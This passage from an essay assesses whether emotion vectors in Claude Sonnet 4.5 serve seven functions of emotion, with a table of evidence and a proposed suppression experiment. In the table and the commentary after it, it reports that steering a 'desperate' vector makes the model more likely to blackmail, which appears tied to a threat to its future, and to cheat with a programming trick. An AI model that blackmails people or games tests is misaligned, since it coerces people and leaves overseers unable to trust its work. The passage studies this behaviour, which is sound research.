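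The neuroscientist Nicole Rust is more favourable. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, she argues that Claude's states help it to solve problems, much as anxiety about an exam makes people study. Her example is a long programming session in which the "desperate" vector became active as Claude noticed that it had used 501,000 tokens, and Claude wrote that it needed to be efficient. Rust says that the vector prompted this remark. But the researchers observed that session without steering the model, so noticing the total may have caused both the vector's activity and the remark. Her point that the same vector leads to different behaviour in different situations is better supported.

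### The seven functions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The table applies the seven functions from earlier to this evidence. Persistence has two rows because an emotion's effects can outlast the state itself.

| Function | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Shown | "Afraid" becomes more active as a dose of Tylenol rises to dangerous levels, and cheating increases with the strength of "desperate" |
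| Valence | Shown for stated choices | Positive vectors generally make an activity more attractive and negative ones less |
| Persistence of effects | Partly shown | A good or bad marriage affects the response to a later description of a party |
| Persistence of the state | Not shown | The team looked for a lasting emotional state and found no convincing sign of one |
| Generalisation | Partly shown | Many situations activate a vector and steering with it affects many tasks, but nobody has shown an emotion from one task spreading to another by itself |
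| Coordinated change | Partly shown | One vector changes choices, tone and actions, but its effects on attention and memory are unmeasured |
| Priority over current goals | Not tested | Alex's own instructions raised the question of its future |
| Flexible link to action | Shown | "Desperate" leads to blackmail in one setting and a programming trick in another, and the model works out the details |

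The verdict of "partly shown" for coordinated change is the most open to dispute. The "desperate" representation does fairly well by the standard of the fruit fly's clock, because changing this one representation makes blackmail, cheating and harsh replies all more common. A critic could answer that these are all outputs, whereas the standard was meant for changes throughout an animal. The verdict seems fair until someone measures how steering affects Claude's attention and its recall of what it has read.

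Priority would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could give the model a long routine job, such as sorting invoices, and halfway through add a message that the whole archive is about to be deleted. In half the runs, she could suppress the "afraid" and "desperate" vectors. Suppose that without suppression the model usually stopped sorting to deal with the deletion and ignored minor requests until it had finished, but with suppression it kept sorting. The vectors would then be serving the function that Simon assigned to emotion. She would also need to suppress an unemotional vector in other runs, since the model might keep sorting only because it had failed to process the message.
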